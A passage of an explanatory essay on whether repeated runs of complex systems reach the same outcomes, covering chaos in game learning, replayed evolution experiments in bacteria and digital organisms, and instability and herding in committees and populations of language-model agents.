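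All the irregular behaviour in this model comes from overshooting. If the commuters adjusted continuously instead of once a day, the share would move straight to b and stop there, no matter how large a was.

### Chaos without overshooting

In rock-scissors-paper, learners can behave chaotically even when they adjust continuously. Sato and Crutchfield recount a 2002 result by Sato, Akiyama and Farmer about two players with perfect memory in a zero-sum version of the game. The players' strategies cycle in regular patterns if ties score zero, but some runs become chaotic if ties give one player points at the other's expense.

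In a rock-paper-scissors example where a tie gives one player 0.5 and the other −0.5, whether the motion is regular or chaotic depends on where the players start, so a forecaster needs to know this even if they know the game and the learning rule exactly. In two runs, the second player begins by choosing rock 10 per cent of the time, scissors 20 per cent and paper 70 per cent. The motion is regular if the first player begins with 30 per cent rock, 5 per cent scissors and 65 per cent paper, but chaotic if the first player begins with 5 per cent rock, 35 per cent scissors and 60 per cent paper.

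These runs do not approach an attractor, because learning with perfect memory in a zero-sum game conserves a quantity that acts like energy. If the players gradually forget past rewards, that quantity is no longer conserved, and runs settle onto attractors. Sato and Crutchfield calculated the Lyapunov exponents in this case for many tie rewards and found that the largest exponent was positive over a considerable part of the range, so chaos here does not require a carefully chosen game.

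### Random games with fifty moves

Rock-scissors-paper has only three moves. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) generated random two-player games with 50 possible moves per player to find out what usually happens in larger games. They drew the payoffs for every pair of moves from a bell curve and kept them fixed while the players learned.

Each player keeps a score Q for every move, called its *attraction*. After each round, the scores change by the rule

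new Qᵢ = (1 − α) × old Qᵢ + payoff of move i,

where the payoff is the average that move i would have earned against the opponent's current mixture of moves. The player then chooses move i with a probability proportional to e^(βQᵢ). Three numbers determine what kind of behaviour to expect:

- α is the rate of forgetting. With α = 0.01, a payoff from 100 rounds ago still has 37 per cent of its original weight, while with α = 0.1 it has almost none.
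- β is the intensity of choice. If β is zero, the players choose at random, and if it is large they nearly always choose the move with the highest score.
- Γ measures how the two players' payoffs are related. At Γ = −1 the game is zero-sum, and at Γ = 0 the payoffs are unrelated.

Galla and Farmer ran many such games and mapped the results. Learning usually settles at a fixed point if the game is close to zero-sum and the players forget quickly. If the payoffs are less closely related and the players have long memories, the strategies usually follow a cycle or a chaotic attractor. Games with the same α, β and Γ may behave differently near the boundary between these two regions, but they behave fairly consistently farther from it.

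They then used methods from the physics of disordered materials to calculate where the boundary should lie in the limit of infinitely many moves, and the result agreed well with the simulations. For small α and β, only the ratio α/β matters. A forecaster who knows this ratio and Γ can therefore often predict whether the players will settle down, without knowing any individual payoff. This is possible even in the chaotic region, where nobody can forecast which moves the players will favour 1,000 rounds later. But the calculation only separates stable learning from everything else, so telling cycles from chaos still requires a simulation.

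The chaotic attractors also differ in *dimension*, roughly the number of independent directions in which the motion can vary. A player could try to predict an opponent by finding a similar situation in the record and assuming that the same thing will happen next. If the match has to be within a tenth of the range in every direction, the player needs about 100 past observations for a two-dimensional attractor and about ten billion for a ten-dimensional one. Galla and Farmer found attractors with so many dimensions that the motion was practically indistinguishable from chance. The highest dimensions occurred with long memories and Γ around −0.6, for reasons Galla and Farmer say they do not understand.

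A record of past behaviour long enough to forecast such a game may be impossible to collect, so better data may not make its particular course predictable. Galla and Farmer also conjecture, without proof, that some games are inherently unlearnable, so that any learning method would lead to chaos of this kind.

### More players

Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the map to any number of players, p. When the payoffs are unrelated (Γ = 0), they calculate that learning settles at a single fixed point only if

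α/β > √(e(p − 1)),

where e is about 2.718. The following table applies this to players with β = 0.05. Their memory is about 1/α rounds long, in the sense that all past payoffs together have as much weight as 1/α fresh ones.

| Players | Smallest α/β for stable learning | Longest memory for stable learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 12 rounds |
| 3 | 2.33 | 9 rounds |
| 5 | 3.30 | 6 rounds |
| 10 | 4.95 | 4 rounds |

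If the players' interests conflict (Γ below zero), most of the unstable region is chaotic. Part of the unstable region is also chaotic in zero-sum games with three or more players, but a two-player zero-sum game is stable if the players forget at all. If the players' interests are aligned (Γ above zero), players with long memories settle at one of several possible fixed points. The outcome is again path-dependent, so a forecaster has to know which basin the players are in to predict it.

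Testing these results for large groups is hard, because a game with ten players and ten moves each has 100 billion payoffs. Sanders and colleagues ran simulations with two to five players and had to reduce the number of moves from 50 to 4 as they added players. The calculated boundary was quite accurate with two players. With five players and four moves, it consistently overstated the range of games in which learning fails to settle down, which they attribute to the small number of moves. The evidence that chaos becomes the norm in larger groups is therefore almost entirely theoretical.

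### Whether random games are typical

Real games tend to have structure that random payoffs almost never produce. In the two-road game, for example, a road takes longer to travel when more people use it, and slow learners always reach the steady state. A forecaster who ignored this structure and looked up the game's α/β and Γ on Galla and Farmer's map could easily be wrong. Galla and Farmer argue that anyone can place a given game on the map because any table of payoffs is a possible draw from their bell curve, but this is true even of very unusual tables.

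Whether learning becomes chaotic also depends on which players affect each other's payoffs. Czechowski and Piliouras (2022), in *Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning*, study games in which each player has two moves and is affected by only one other player, as when every firm in a chain reacts only to its supplier. They prove that a broad class of continuous learning rules cannot produce chaos in these games, whatever the payoffs and however many players there are. The players can settle down or cycle. In the random games of Sanders and colleagues, by contrast, every player's payoff depends on everyone's move. The size of a population is therefore not enough to conclude that it will be chaotic.

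Another objection is that real people may learn more cleverly than these simulated players. The rule for updating attractions is a special case of one that economists have fitted to people's choices in laboratory games. According to Galla and Farmer, the pooled results suggest an α/β of about 0.03, which could place people in the chaotic region if the game is not close to zero-sum. But the estimates vary a lot between games, and the laboratory games had only a few moves, so Galla and Farmer say extrapolating to complicated games requires care.

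More sophisticated learners cannot always reach an equilibrium either. In 2023, Jason Milionis, Christos Papadimitriou and colleagues proved that in some games, no learning dynamics from a very broad class converge from every starting point to Nash equilibria, the kind of equilibrium that Arthur described at El Farol. The theorem rules out a universal guarantee that learning will settle down, but it does not imply chaos, since players who fail to reach an equilibrium may cycle instead. As with the games in which learning can simulate any computer, it also does not show how many of the games that people actually play are like this.

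### Committees of language models

Language models have no payoff table and their state is text, so none of these maps applies to them directly. But we can still run the same group twice from slightly different starts and measure how far the runs separate. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) did this with committees of five language-model agents. Each committee discussed a policy question for 20 rounds and then chose one of three options. In every round, each agent wrote an argument and stated how strongly it preferred each option.

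Shimao and colleagues ran the models on their own hardware and removed every source of chance, so repeating a run with the same text gave exactly the same discussion. They then wrote 20 versions of each question with the same meaning: the original, ten rephrasings and nine that differed only in formatting. These small changes alone made the committees' average preferences move apart over the rounds on nearly all of the 12 policy questions, and often changed the final decision.

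The wording affected some decisions even when the same agents answered once without discussion, though often fewer, so the discussion did not cause all of the difference. Rewording also slightly changes the question itself, and if the new wording stays in the agents' instructions throughout, it influences every round. A pure test of sensitivity to the starting state would change something once and then not influence the committee again.

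They also tested commercial models, which they reached over the internet. They set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. Even so, repeated runs with identical text diverged. For each type of committee, Shimao and colleagues calculated the average distance between runs in every round and fitted an exponential growth rate to rounds 3 to 20. These are the results for one policy question:

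| Committee | Growth rate per round | Implied growth from round 3 to round 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.022 | 1.5 times |
| One model, assigned roles | 0.054 | 2.5 times |
| Several models, no roles | 0.095 | 5.0 times |
| Several models, assigned roles | 0.052 | 2.4 times |

Assigning roles and mixing models each made the runs diverge faster, but doing both did not speed up divergence further. In committees with roles, removing the chair, who sums up the discussion, slowed divergence the most on this question.

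Even the highest of these rates is well below the doubling rule's exponent of 0.69 per step. At 0.095 per round, a difference takes about seven rounds to double. At 0.022 it takes about 31, which is more rounds than the whole discussion lasted.

The rates are also weak evidence that the committees amplify differences at all. If the commercial systems added a little fresh randomness in every round and nothing amplified it, the distance between runs would grow roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Fitting an exponential to rounds 3 to 20 of such a process gives a rate of about 0.05, in the middle of the range in the table. If the runs drifted apart at a constant speed, the fitted rate would be about 0.10. Positive rates of this size therefore do not show exponential growth. Shimao and colleagues also regard the reruns of commercial systems as weaker evidence of amplification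 than the experiments on their own hardware. They call their rates operational measures of instability and do not claim to have proved chaos.

When Shimao and colleagues cut the number of earlier arguments agents could see from 15 to 3, differences grew more slowly in all four policy questions where they tried it. This suggests that differences grow partly because agents keep reusing and answering earlier arguments. Forgetting has a similar stabilising effect in random games, although players there forget payoffs rather than lose access to text.

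### Close calls between words

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, looked for the places where two discussions first differ. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible token, and in these experiments it always picked the one with the highest score. The *margin* is the gap between the two highest scores. If "public" scores 10.02 and "private" scores 10.00, a tiny change inside the model can reverse the choice, and every later agent then reads a different word.

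Researchers replayed a recorded discussion exactly, stopped at a chosen token, and altered the model's internal numbers once by a controlled amount. The text changed within the next ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials at low-margin positions and in none of 2,560 trials at high-margin positions.

More than half of the 604 changes came from the largest alteration, which was as big as the model's internal state itself. Subtracting the subtotals that Shimao and Khern-am-nuai report gives this breakdown for the low-margin positions:

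| Size of the alteration, relative to the internal state | Trials in which the text changed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 334 of 640 (52%) |
| 0.3 | 128 of 640 (20%) |
| 0.001 to 0.1 | 142 of 3,200 (4%) |

(The remaining 640 trials seem to be controls with no alteration.)

The direction of the alteration also mattered. In a separate test at selected positions, alterations designed to narrow the margin changed the text in 43 per cent of trials, while equally large alterations designed to widen it did so in 2.5 per cent. This is good evidence that the text is easier to change where the margin is narrow. The basic contrast between low and high margins also held for five other policy questions and for a smaller model.

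Under the doubling rule, even the smallest error eventually becomes large. In this kind of committee, a small disturbance can disappear, because only text and the agents' stated preferences pass from one agent to the next. If the disturbance doesn't change any token or preference, the next agent receives exactly the same input. If it does change one, the difference is immediately as large as a whole word. The formula for the prediction horizon relies on errors growing smoothly from any size, so it may not give a sensible answer for such a committee. A forecaster who ran a copy of the committee and got a single important word wrong might lose track of the original at once.

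Many changes in wording have little effect on the outcome. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai ran 15 of the altered discussions to the end. The text remained different in all 15, but only four showed a change in the agents' preferences or the decision, including three that ended with a different decision. They had selected these discussions because the text had already changed, so three out of 15 does not estimate how often a committee would reach a different decision in normal use. The artificial alterations also do not imitate ordinary hardware noise, and most of the work used one fairly small model and one policy question.

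Neither committee study establishes chaos in the mathematical sense, and the second does not show that discussion makes a group more sensitive than a single model. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai propose comparing committees with single agents and with groups whose members cannot read one another's messages. If a changed word led to a different decision equally often in all three, interaction between the agents would not be the cause.

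## Whether repeated runs of evolution reach the same kinds of behaviour

Chance mutations send every lineage down its own path, and biologists have long argued about whether different paths can still lead to the same outcome. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life and letting it run again, and he doubted that even a million replays would produce anything like *Homo sapiens* (quoted in Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018, *Contingency and determinism in evolution*).

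Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, thinks that life can take many routes but that its "destinations are limited", in the words of National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations*. His evidence is convergence, the separate evolution of similar traits in different lineages. One of his examples in *Evolution* is the motor that turns the flagellum, which evolved independently in bacteria and in archaea, another large group of single-celled organisms. For the opposing view, Longo and colleagues also used the bacterial flagellum, as an example of a function that nobody could have listed beforehand.

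A list of convergences cannot settle the dispute, because nobody knows how many lineages could have evolved the same trait but did not. In a replay experiment, researchers can count these failures by starting many populations from the same state and recording which ones evolve the trait. Gould thought such an experiment impossible, but biologists now run small versions with microbes and self-copying computer programs.

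### Adaptation, chance and history

In 1988 Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone. They live in flasks with a little glucose, and by 2018 they had passed 65,000 generations. His group freezes samples every 500 generations and can revive them.

In 1995 Michael Travisano, Lenski and colleagues used these bacteria to measure three influences separately. *Adaptation* is the change all populations share. *Chance* is the variation among populations with the same ancestor, and *history* is the additional variation among populations whose ancestors differ. The researchers took one clone from each of the 12 populations after 2,000 generations and founded three new populations from each clone. All 36 then evolved for 1,000 generations on maltose, a different sugar.

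The following invented figures, with only three ancestors, show how the calculation works:

| Ancestor | Fitness on maltose at the start | Its three populations at the end | Their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1.18, 1.20, 1.22 | 1.20 |
| B | 0.90 | 1.21, 1.23, 1.25 | 1.23 |
| C | 1.10 | 1.20, 1.22, 1.24 | 1.22 |

Adaptation raised the overall average from 0.90 to about 1.22. Populations with the same ancestor vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02. The three group averages have a standard deviation of about 0.015, of which chance alone would produce 0.02/√3, or about 0.012. Subtracting the chance variance from the total variance of the group averages leaves a standard deviation of about 0.01 due to history, compared with 0.20 at the start.

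The real bacteria behaved in much the same way. Blount and colleagues report that the clones differed greatly in initial fitness on maltose but that their descendants rapidly converged. Travisano and colleagues also measured cell size, which is only weakly related to fitness, and found that history and chance influenced it more strongly than they influenced fitness. According to the website of the long-running experiment, the LTEE, fitness should be the more repeatable measure because it combines the effects of all the underlying changes. Two populations can therefore reach the same fitness by different means.

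In *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution*, Wagenaar and Adami applied the same design to Avida, a system whose organisms are short computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors. A program in Avida can earn extra processor time by performing a calculation, such as adding two numbers, and then copies itself faster (*Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*). Wagenaar and Adami moved programs that had adapted to one set of rewards into an environment with a different set.

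The programs adapted quickly, but their history still had a significant effect on their fitness. When the new environment was similar to the old one, adaptation was slower and history mattered more than when the two were very different. Knowing the new conditions may therefore be enough for a rough forecast after a drastic change, but a forecast after a slight change also requires knowing the population's history.

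### A complex function in half the runs

In 2003 Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami used Avida to test how often a complex function called EQU would evolve. EQU compares two binary numbers digit by digit and returns a 1 wherever they match, so for 1100 and 1010 it gives 1001. To compute it, a program has to carry out many instructions in the right order. The researchers also rewarded eight simpler logical functions, with smaller rewards for the easier ones.

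The function EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. The successful lineages built it from simpler functions that had evolved earlier, but they did not all use the same ones, and no particular simpler function was essential. Some lineages passed through mutations that were harmful when they first appeared. When the researchers rewarded only EQU in another 50 populations, none evolved it.

These results show that EQU belongs to the repertoire of Avida under the full set of rewards. The chance that it would evolve in the next run is about even, though 23 successes in 50 runs are compatible with a true probability anywhere between about 33 and 60 per cent. The path by which it would evolve is even harder to predict. But comparing the two sets of rewards supports a firm prediction of Lorenz's second kind, which concerns how results change with conditions. Removing the rewards for simpler functions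 makes EQU much rarer.

This experiment supports Conway Morris's view that evolution can reach the same function by different paths. It gives less support to his view that populations end up with the same functions, because more than half of them had not evolved this one by the end. They might have evolved it later, which no finite experiment can rule out.

### One population in twelve

The flasks in Lenski's experiment contain citrate as well as glucose, but *E. coli* normally cannot grow on citrate when oxygen is present. One of the 12 populations evolved this ability after more than 31,000 generations. Its cell numbers rose several-fold, and its metabolic by-products changed the environment for everything else in the flask. None of the other 11 populations had evolved the ability by 65,000 generations, although it is highly beneficial in these flasks.

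A single, extremely rare mutation might have produced the ability to use citrate, in which case it could have happened at any time in any population. Alternatively, the mutation might have worked only in cells that already carried certain other mutations. In 2008 Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested these explanations by reviving clones from 16 points in the population's history and replaying its evolution thousands of times. If a single rare mutation were enough, early and late clones should have been equally likely to evolve citrate use. Only clones from generation 20,000 or later did so, which suggests that some earlier mutation had made it more likely.

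This kind of dependence, in which the effect of one mutation varies with which others are present, is called *epistasis*. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that epistasis matters to Gould's argument because, without it, earlier mutations would not influence which later ones succeed, and history would have no meaningful effect.

Competition also affected whether citrate use could evolve. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, investigated when citrate use would have helped the cells. According to Blount and colleagues' summary, it would have been slightly beneficial in the original bacteria, but cells that used glucose better were spreading too fast for any citrate users to compete. The mutations that improved glucose use then made citrate use harmful. Later mutations made it slightly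 beneficial again, when competition had eased enough for weak citrate users to survive and improve.

One of the 12 *E. coli* populations in Lenski's experiment evolved the ability to use citrate. That result is compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 0.2 to 38 per cent, so it does not establish a rate of one in twelve. The probability also depends on the conditions. Blount and colleagues mention a later study in which prolonged, intense selection for citrate use produced several more mutants with the ability. *E. coli* was therefore capable of evolving it, but rarely did so under the conditions of Lenski's experiment.

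Evolution can be predictable even when later steps depend on earlier ones. If nearly every population acquires the first mutation, nearly every population can then acquire a second that depends on it. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism and frequent historical contingency* (2024) reports both repeated outcomes and dependence on earlier steps in starving populations. The citrate result was unpredictable because the preparatory steps were rare or came at the wrong time.

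Replays can also reveal regularities that are not apparent from a single run. In another of Lenski's populations, a lineage with lower fitness eventually drove a fitter one extinct. When researchers restarted the competition from early samples, the eventual winners were more likely to produce mutations with large benefits. Ranking the lineages by current fitness would have predicted the wrong winner, but a forecaster who knew their capacity to improve could have done better than chance.

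### Parasites in Tierra

In Avida, the experimenter decides which calculations to reward. The ecologist Thomas Ray avoided such rewards in an earlier system, Tierra. Its organisms were programs that copied themselves in a shared block of computer memory and competed for memory and processor time. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) argued that organisms free to evolve would discover ways of exploiting one another "that we would never think of".

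The first program had 80 instructions. It measured its own length, reserved a block of memory of that size, copied itself into the block and started the copy running. Each program could write only in its own memory and the block it had reserved for its offspring, but it could use other programs' instructions.

Programs in Tierra find their own parts using *templates*. A jump instruction followed by the template 0001 makes the computer search outwards in both directions for the nearest 1110 and continue from there. According to Ray (1995), 48 of the first program's 80 instructions served only to form templates, which marked 12 places in its code, including its beginning, its end and its copying procedure.

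The search for a matching pattern can extend beyond a program into its neighbours. If a mutant has lost its copying procedure, its jump instruction may find the pattern in a neighbour, and the mutant can then copy itself using the neighbour's procedure. Such a mutant is a parasite. It is shorter than its host, so it takes less time to copy, but it cannot reproduce without a host nearby. As parasites multiply, they crowd out the hosts, and many parasites are left without one. When mutation is switched off, the two populations rise and fall in cycles.

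Ray reports in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that some hosts then became immune, and parasites appeared that could get round the immunity. *Hyper-parasites* then evolved, which diverted the parasites' processor time to their own reproduction and drove the parasites to extinction. The remaining hyper-parasites evolved into groups whose members could reproduce only with the help of neighbours, and cheats later invaded these groups.

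According to an account of Tierra published by the arts festival Ars Electronica, immune hosts do not store their own size and position after copying themselves, so a parasite that runs their code loses track of its own. The hosts have to measure themselves again before every copy, which takes time. Parasites can overcome this defence by measuring themselves again too.

The full sequence did not occur in every run. Parasites that could defeat immunity evolved in only some of the runs that immune hosts had come to dominate, and hyper-parasites evolved only sometimes. Ray's accounts give no counts like Lenski's 23 out of 50. The order of the stages is easier to predict than how many will occur, because a parasite cannot evolve to overcome a defence that does not yet exist.

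Ray told the University of Delaware's magazine, Messenger, "I had no idea that Tierra would get all these different types". As with Sims's falling creatures, Ray's surprise is weak evidence that nobody could have foreseen these types. They all have names from biology, so a list of known ecological relationships would have included most of them. Someone who had studied the template search might also have seen that it made parasites possible.

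### Nineteen runs with different random numbers

*Replaying the Tape*, by Taylor and Hallam, compared 19 runs of Cosmos, a system similar to Tierra. The runs started with the same programs and settings and differed only in their random numbers. Unlike in Tierra, programs in Cosmos could not read one another's code, and Tierra's kind of parasite could not evolve.

Some measures, such as the age at which programs died, looked much the same in every run. Others, including the length of the programs and the number of different types, followed different courses. Taylor and Hallam took ten readings of each measure from every run and tested all 171 pairs of runs for differences. They estimated that, on a typical measure in the second group, each run differed significantly from a third to a half of the others. When they compared the changes from one reading to the next, almost all the differences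 disappeared. They concluded that the runs behaved alike in general, but that small differences accumulated into different outcomes.

The number of significant differences probably exaggerates how much the runs diverged. In each pairwise test, the result was most extreme when one run was ahead at all ten readings. Suppose that both runs simply drift at random, with steps drawn from the same distribution. The chance that one of them stays ahead throughout is

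2 × (20 choose 10) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.35.

Each run would then appear to differ from about six of the other 18, even at a strict threshold of one in a thousand. When Taylor and Hallam compared the number of types in each run, a run differed from 6.3 others on average at that threshold. Their data therefore fit 19 draws from one random process, and need not mean that evolution found different kinds of behaviour in different runs.

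They recommend running any experiment in such a system at least nine times because, if each repeat has a two-thirds chance of looking like the original, there is only about a 4 per cent chance that all eight repeats will. Nine runs are enough to discover that results vary but too few to find rare kinds of behaviour, since a behaviour that occurs in one run out of 50 has an 83 per cent chance of being absent from all nine.

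### Core War and a language model

Ray thought that programs written for the game Core War could copy themselves but were unlikely to evolve, because almost any random change would break them. Core War's language, Redcode, has about 10¹¹ possible instructions, counting the numbers attached to each command, while Tierra has only 32. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by having a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write the changes instead of making them at random.

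In Core War, programs called warriors fight inside a simulated computer with 8,000 memory cells. They can overwrite one another's instructions, and a warrior dies when it has no working processes left. Some scatter lethal instructions through memory, others make many copies of themselves, and others search for an enemy before attacking. Kumar and colleagues gave a warrior more points the longer it survived and the fewer others were alive at the same time. In a fight between two, if one dies halfway through, the survivor scores 1.5 points and the loser 0.5.

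The process ran 96 times, each time starting from a different human-written warrior. In the first round, the language model repeatedly modified warriors, and the program kept those that did best against the original. In the second round, new warriors had to do well against both the original and the first winner. In other versions, new warriors faced only the latest winner or the latest few.

Kumar and colleagues then tested each round's champions against 317 human-written warriors that had played no part in their evolution. A champion's *generality* was the share of these warriors it beat or tied, and its performance profile was the list of its scores against all 317. To compare the champions' code, the researchers used an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model produces from a text, with similar texts getting similar numbers.

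Generality rose on average over the rounds. The performance profiles became more alike across the 96 runs, while the variation in the code stayed about the same. Within each run, the profiles changed more slowly in later rounds, partly because each new opponent made up a smaller share of a growing list.

The convergence across runs was weak. It did not appear in every run, and Kumar and colleagues could detect it only by combining many runs. They fitted a logarithmic curve, on which the differences between runs would shrink only as much from round 10 to round 100 as from round 1 to round 10. On that curve, complete convergence would take exponentially many rounds. They suggest that the runs are approaching a universal attractor in the space of profiles, but a slow reduction in differences over a limited number of rounds does not show that the runs will ever fully converge.

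Kumar and colleagues also tested whether they could predict a warrior's generality without running its fights. A linear regression on the code embeddings explained a little under half of the variation (R² = 0.461) among warriors it had not been fitted to. They say that better predictors could challenge the belief, which they trace to Wolfram, that one cannot predict complex systems without simulating them in full. But generality is an average over 317 opponents, and averages are usually easier to predict than single fights. Fitting the regression also required warriors whose fights had already been simulated.

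Part of the regression's success may have little to do with how the programs work. Kumar and colleagues print two evolved warriors called "Ring Warrior Enhanced v9" and "Spiral Bomber Optimized v22", with comments that the language model wrote. If the embeddings included such names, a high version number could have indicated a warrior from late in a run, and later warriors tend to be more general. Removing names and comments, and testing on runs not used to fit the regression, would better show how much the instructions themselves predict.

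### Where the sameness comes from

Kumar and colleagues attribute the convergence to selection, which acts on what a warrior does and not on how its code is written. The code stayed as varied as before, which supports this explanation. If the convergence had come from the language model's tendency to write a particular program, the code should have become more alike too. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* reports a similar contrast in viruses, where the mutations did not come from a language model.

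The language model could still be responsible for some of the convergence. It made every change in all 96 runs, and it may have tended to produce certain tactics, such as starting many processes at once, while expressing them in different code. This bias would then have accumulated from round to round, as the effects of selection would. To separate the two, researchers could let the model modify warriors for the same number of rounds but choose the survivors at random. If the profiles still converged, selection would not be the cause. They could also repeat the experiment with several unrelated models. Kumar and colleagues tried larger models and saw no significant gain in performance, but that result does not show whether those models would have arrived at the same profiles.

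Blount and colleagues found that biological evolution tends to repeat itself when the founding populations are closely related, perhaps because they share genes and ways of developing, and that outcomes differ more among more distantly related lineages. Lenski's 12 populations all descend from one cell. Similarly, 96 runs that share a language model are more closely related than their different starting warriors suggest, so their agreement is weaker evidence about what other populations would do.

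The choice of measure may also create some of the sameness. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the variance in results against a particular opponent is highest, at 0.25, when half of the champions beat it. The variance falls to 0.16 when 80 per cent beat it, even if they all win in different ways. Once most champions are winning, improvement alone can therefore make their profiles look more alike. Comparing only champions of equal generality would remove most of this effect.

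The code measure has the opposite weakness, because an embedding may place two warriors far apart when they use the same tactic with different labels and comments. The finding that behaviour converged while code did not therefore depends on both measures. A direct count of the runs that ended with each recognisable tactic would be easier to interpret.

### How broad a kind has to be

Woodpeckers dig grubs out of dead wood with their beaks and eat them. The aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, does the same with its teeth and a long, thin finger. Conway Morris and Gould could agree on every fact about these animals, yet Conway Morris could count one solution that evolved twice and Gould could count two different solutions.

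Lenski's 12 populations show how much the answer can vary within a single experiment. The figures come from Blount and colleagues:

| What evolved | Populations |
|---|---|
| Higher fitness, faster growth and larger cells | 12 of 12 |
| A much higher mutation rate | 6 of 12 |
| Growth on citrate | 1 of 12 |
| Any particular complete set of mutations | no two alike |

Beneficial mutations often occurred in the same genes in several populations, but rarely at the same position in the DNA. Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies and likewise found that populations differed least in fitness, more in other traits, and most in their genes. They conclude that repeatable outcomes are common "at least when defined broadly".

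The broadest descriptions hold across repeated runs partly because they rule out so few outcomes. Selection favours whatever reproduces faster, so predicting that fitness will rise in a new environment is nearly always correct. Predicting that Tierra's programs would get shorter is more informative, because it specifies how they would reproduce faster. Messenger reports that the smallest program had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the first, though some much larger programs also appeared and soon went extinct.

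A broad forecast can also be right and still miss the most important event. Someone who predicted in 1988 that all 12 populations would become fitter would have been correct, but that prediction would not have included one of them starting to live on citrate and growing several-fold in number.

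## Whether repeated runs of language-model populations reach the same outcomes

Lenski could restart his bacteria from frozen samples. The closest equivalent for human populations is Music Lab, an online experiment that ran eight copies of the same small music market in parallel. Researchers have since repeated Music Lab with language models, and others have run many trials in which models converse or agree on names.

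### Music Lab

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of whom came from a website for teenagers. Participants could play a song, rate it and then download it. About a fifth of them made these choices without any information about other people. The experiment randomly assigned the rest to one of eight "worlds", where they saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song, with every count starting at zero.

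The researchers ran this experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world both times. They arranged the songs randomly in the first experiment and put the most downloaded songs at the top of a list in the second, which made other people's choices harder to ignore.

To compare the worlds, the researchers calculated each song's market share, meaning its share of all downloads in that world. *Unpredictability*, U, is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds, taken over all pairs of worlds and then over all songs. Here is an invented example with three songs:

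| Song | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 60% | 20 points |
| B | 30% | 60% | 30% | 20 points |
| C | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

Song A's share differs by 30 points between worlds 1 and 2, by 0 between 1 and 3, and by 30 between 2 and 3, an average of 20 points. U is the average of the last column, 13.3 points. Multiplying U by half the number of songs gives 20 per cent, which is the average percentage of one world's downloads that would have to go to a different song to make its shares match another world's.

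The shares in this example are always 60, 30 and 10 per cent, so anyone could predict how unequal the market will be without knowing whether A or B will win. The real results were similar but less regular. In both experiments, all eight worlds were more unequal than the group that chose independently, and inequality was greater in the second experiment than in the first. U also rose with the strength of the influence. Sorting the list by popularity therefore made the hits bigger and made it harder to predict which songs they would be.

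A song's share among the independent participants partly predicted its success. Salganik and colleagues report that the best songs by this measure never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. They conclude that knowing more about the songs or the participants could not remove this unpredictability. Like the limit on forecasting retweets, this limit depends on what the forecaster knows, and it need not apply to someone who knew exactly who would arrive and in what order.

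### The same market with language models

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with 13 language models and 168,480 agents. Each population consisted of copies of one model with different invented profiles, each listing an age, a gender, a country and two favourite kinds of music. The 48 songs were new and came from a music generator, and the agents received only titles and lyrics. Each agent chose four titles from the list, read the lyrics of those songs and decided whether to recommend each one.

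Each model had one independent world of 1,440 agents and 16 worlds of 720 agents where agents could see the recommendation counts. In eight of these 16, the titles were in random order (weak influence), and in the other eight the most recommended titles were at the top (strong influence).

Inequality was again predictable. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all songs have equal shares and close to 1 when one song has almost everything. It averaged 0.45 in the independent worlds, 0.71 under weak influence and 0.79 under strong influence. It rose in all 13 populations under strong influence and in 12 under weak influence.

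The winning songs differed between worlds. Under strong influence, U averaged 0.0239, meaning that 57 per cent of one world's recommendations would have to go to different songs to match another world's. Between random halves of an independent world, the figure is 7 per cent. The eight models without a separate reasoning stage averaged 70 per cent, and the five reasoning models averaged about 37 per cent.

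Hashemi and colleagues made word choice less random by lowering the temperature of the eight non-reasoning models from 1.0 to 0.7, but U rose slightly. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four reduced the 57 per cent figure only to 48 per cent.

### Thirty early agents

Hashemi and colleagues then compared two ways of forecasting the songs' shares. One uses the independent world, which is available before the run starts. The other uses the recommendations of the first 30 agents, about 4 per cent of the population, to forecast those of everyone after them. These are some of the correlations under strong influence:

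| Population | Independent world and final shares | First 30 and later shares |
|---|---|---|
| People (Music Lab) | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.12 | 0.998 |

With Gemma 3 4B, a small model, the outcome was almost impossible to predict beforehand but almost fully predictable once 30 agents had chosen. Early choices affected the outcome even more than early draws do in a Pólya urn. The first 30 choices predicted the outcome better than the information available beforehand in all 13 populations under strong influence and in 12 of 13 under weak influence.

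Early choices also reflect how appealing the songs are, so a high correlation in the last column does not by itself show that accidents decided the outcome. For GPT-5, the two forecasts may largely contain the same information. A sharper test would check whether the first 30 agents' choices predict how a world will differ from the other seven.

### Whether the market corrects itself

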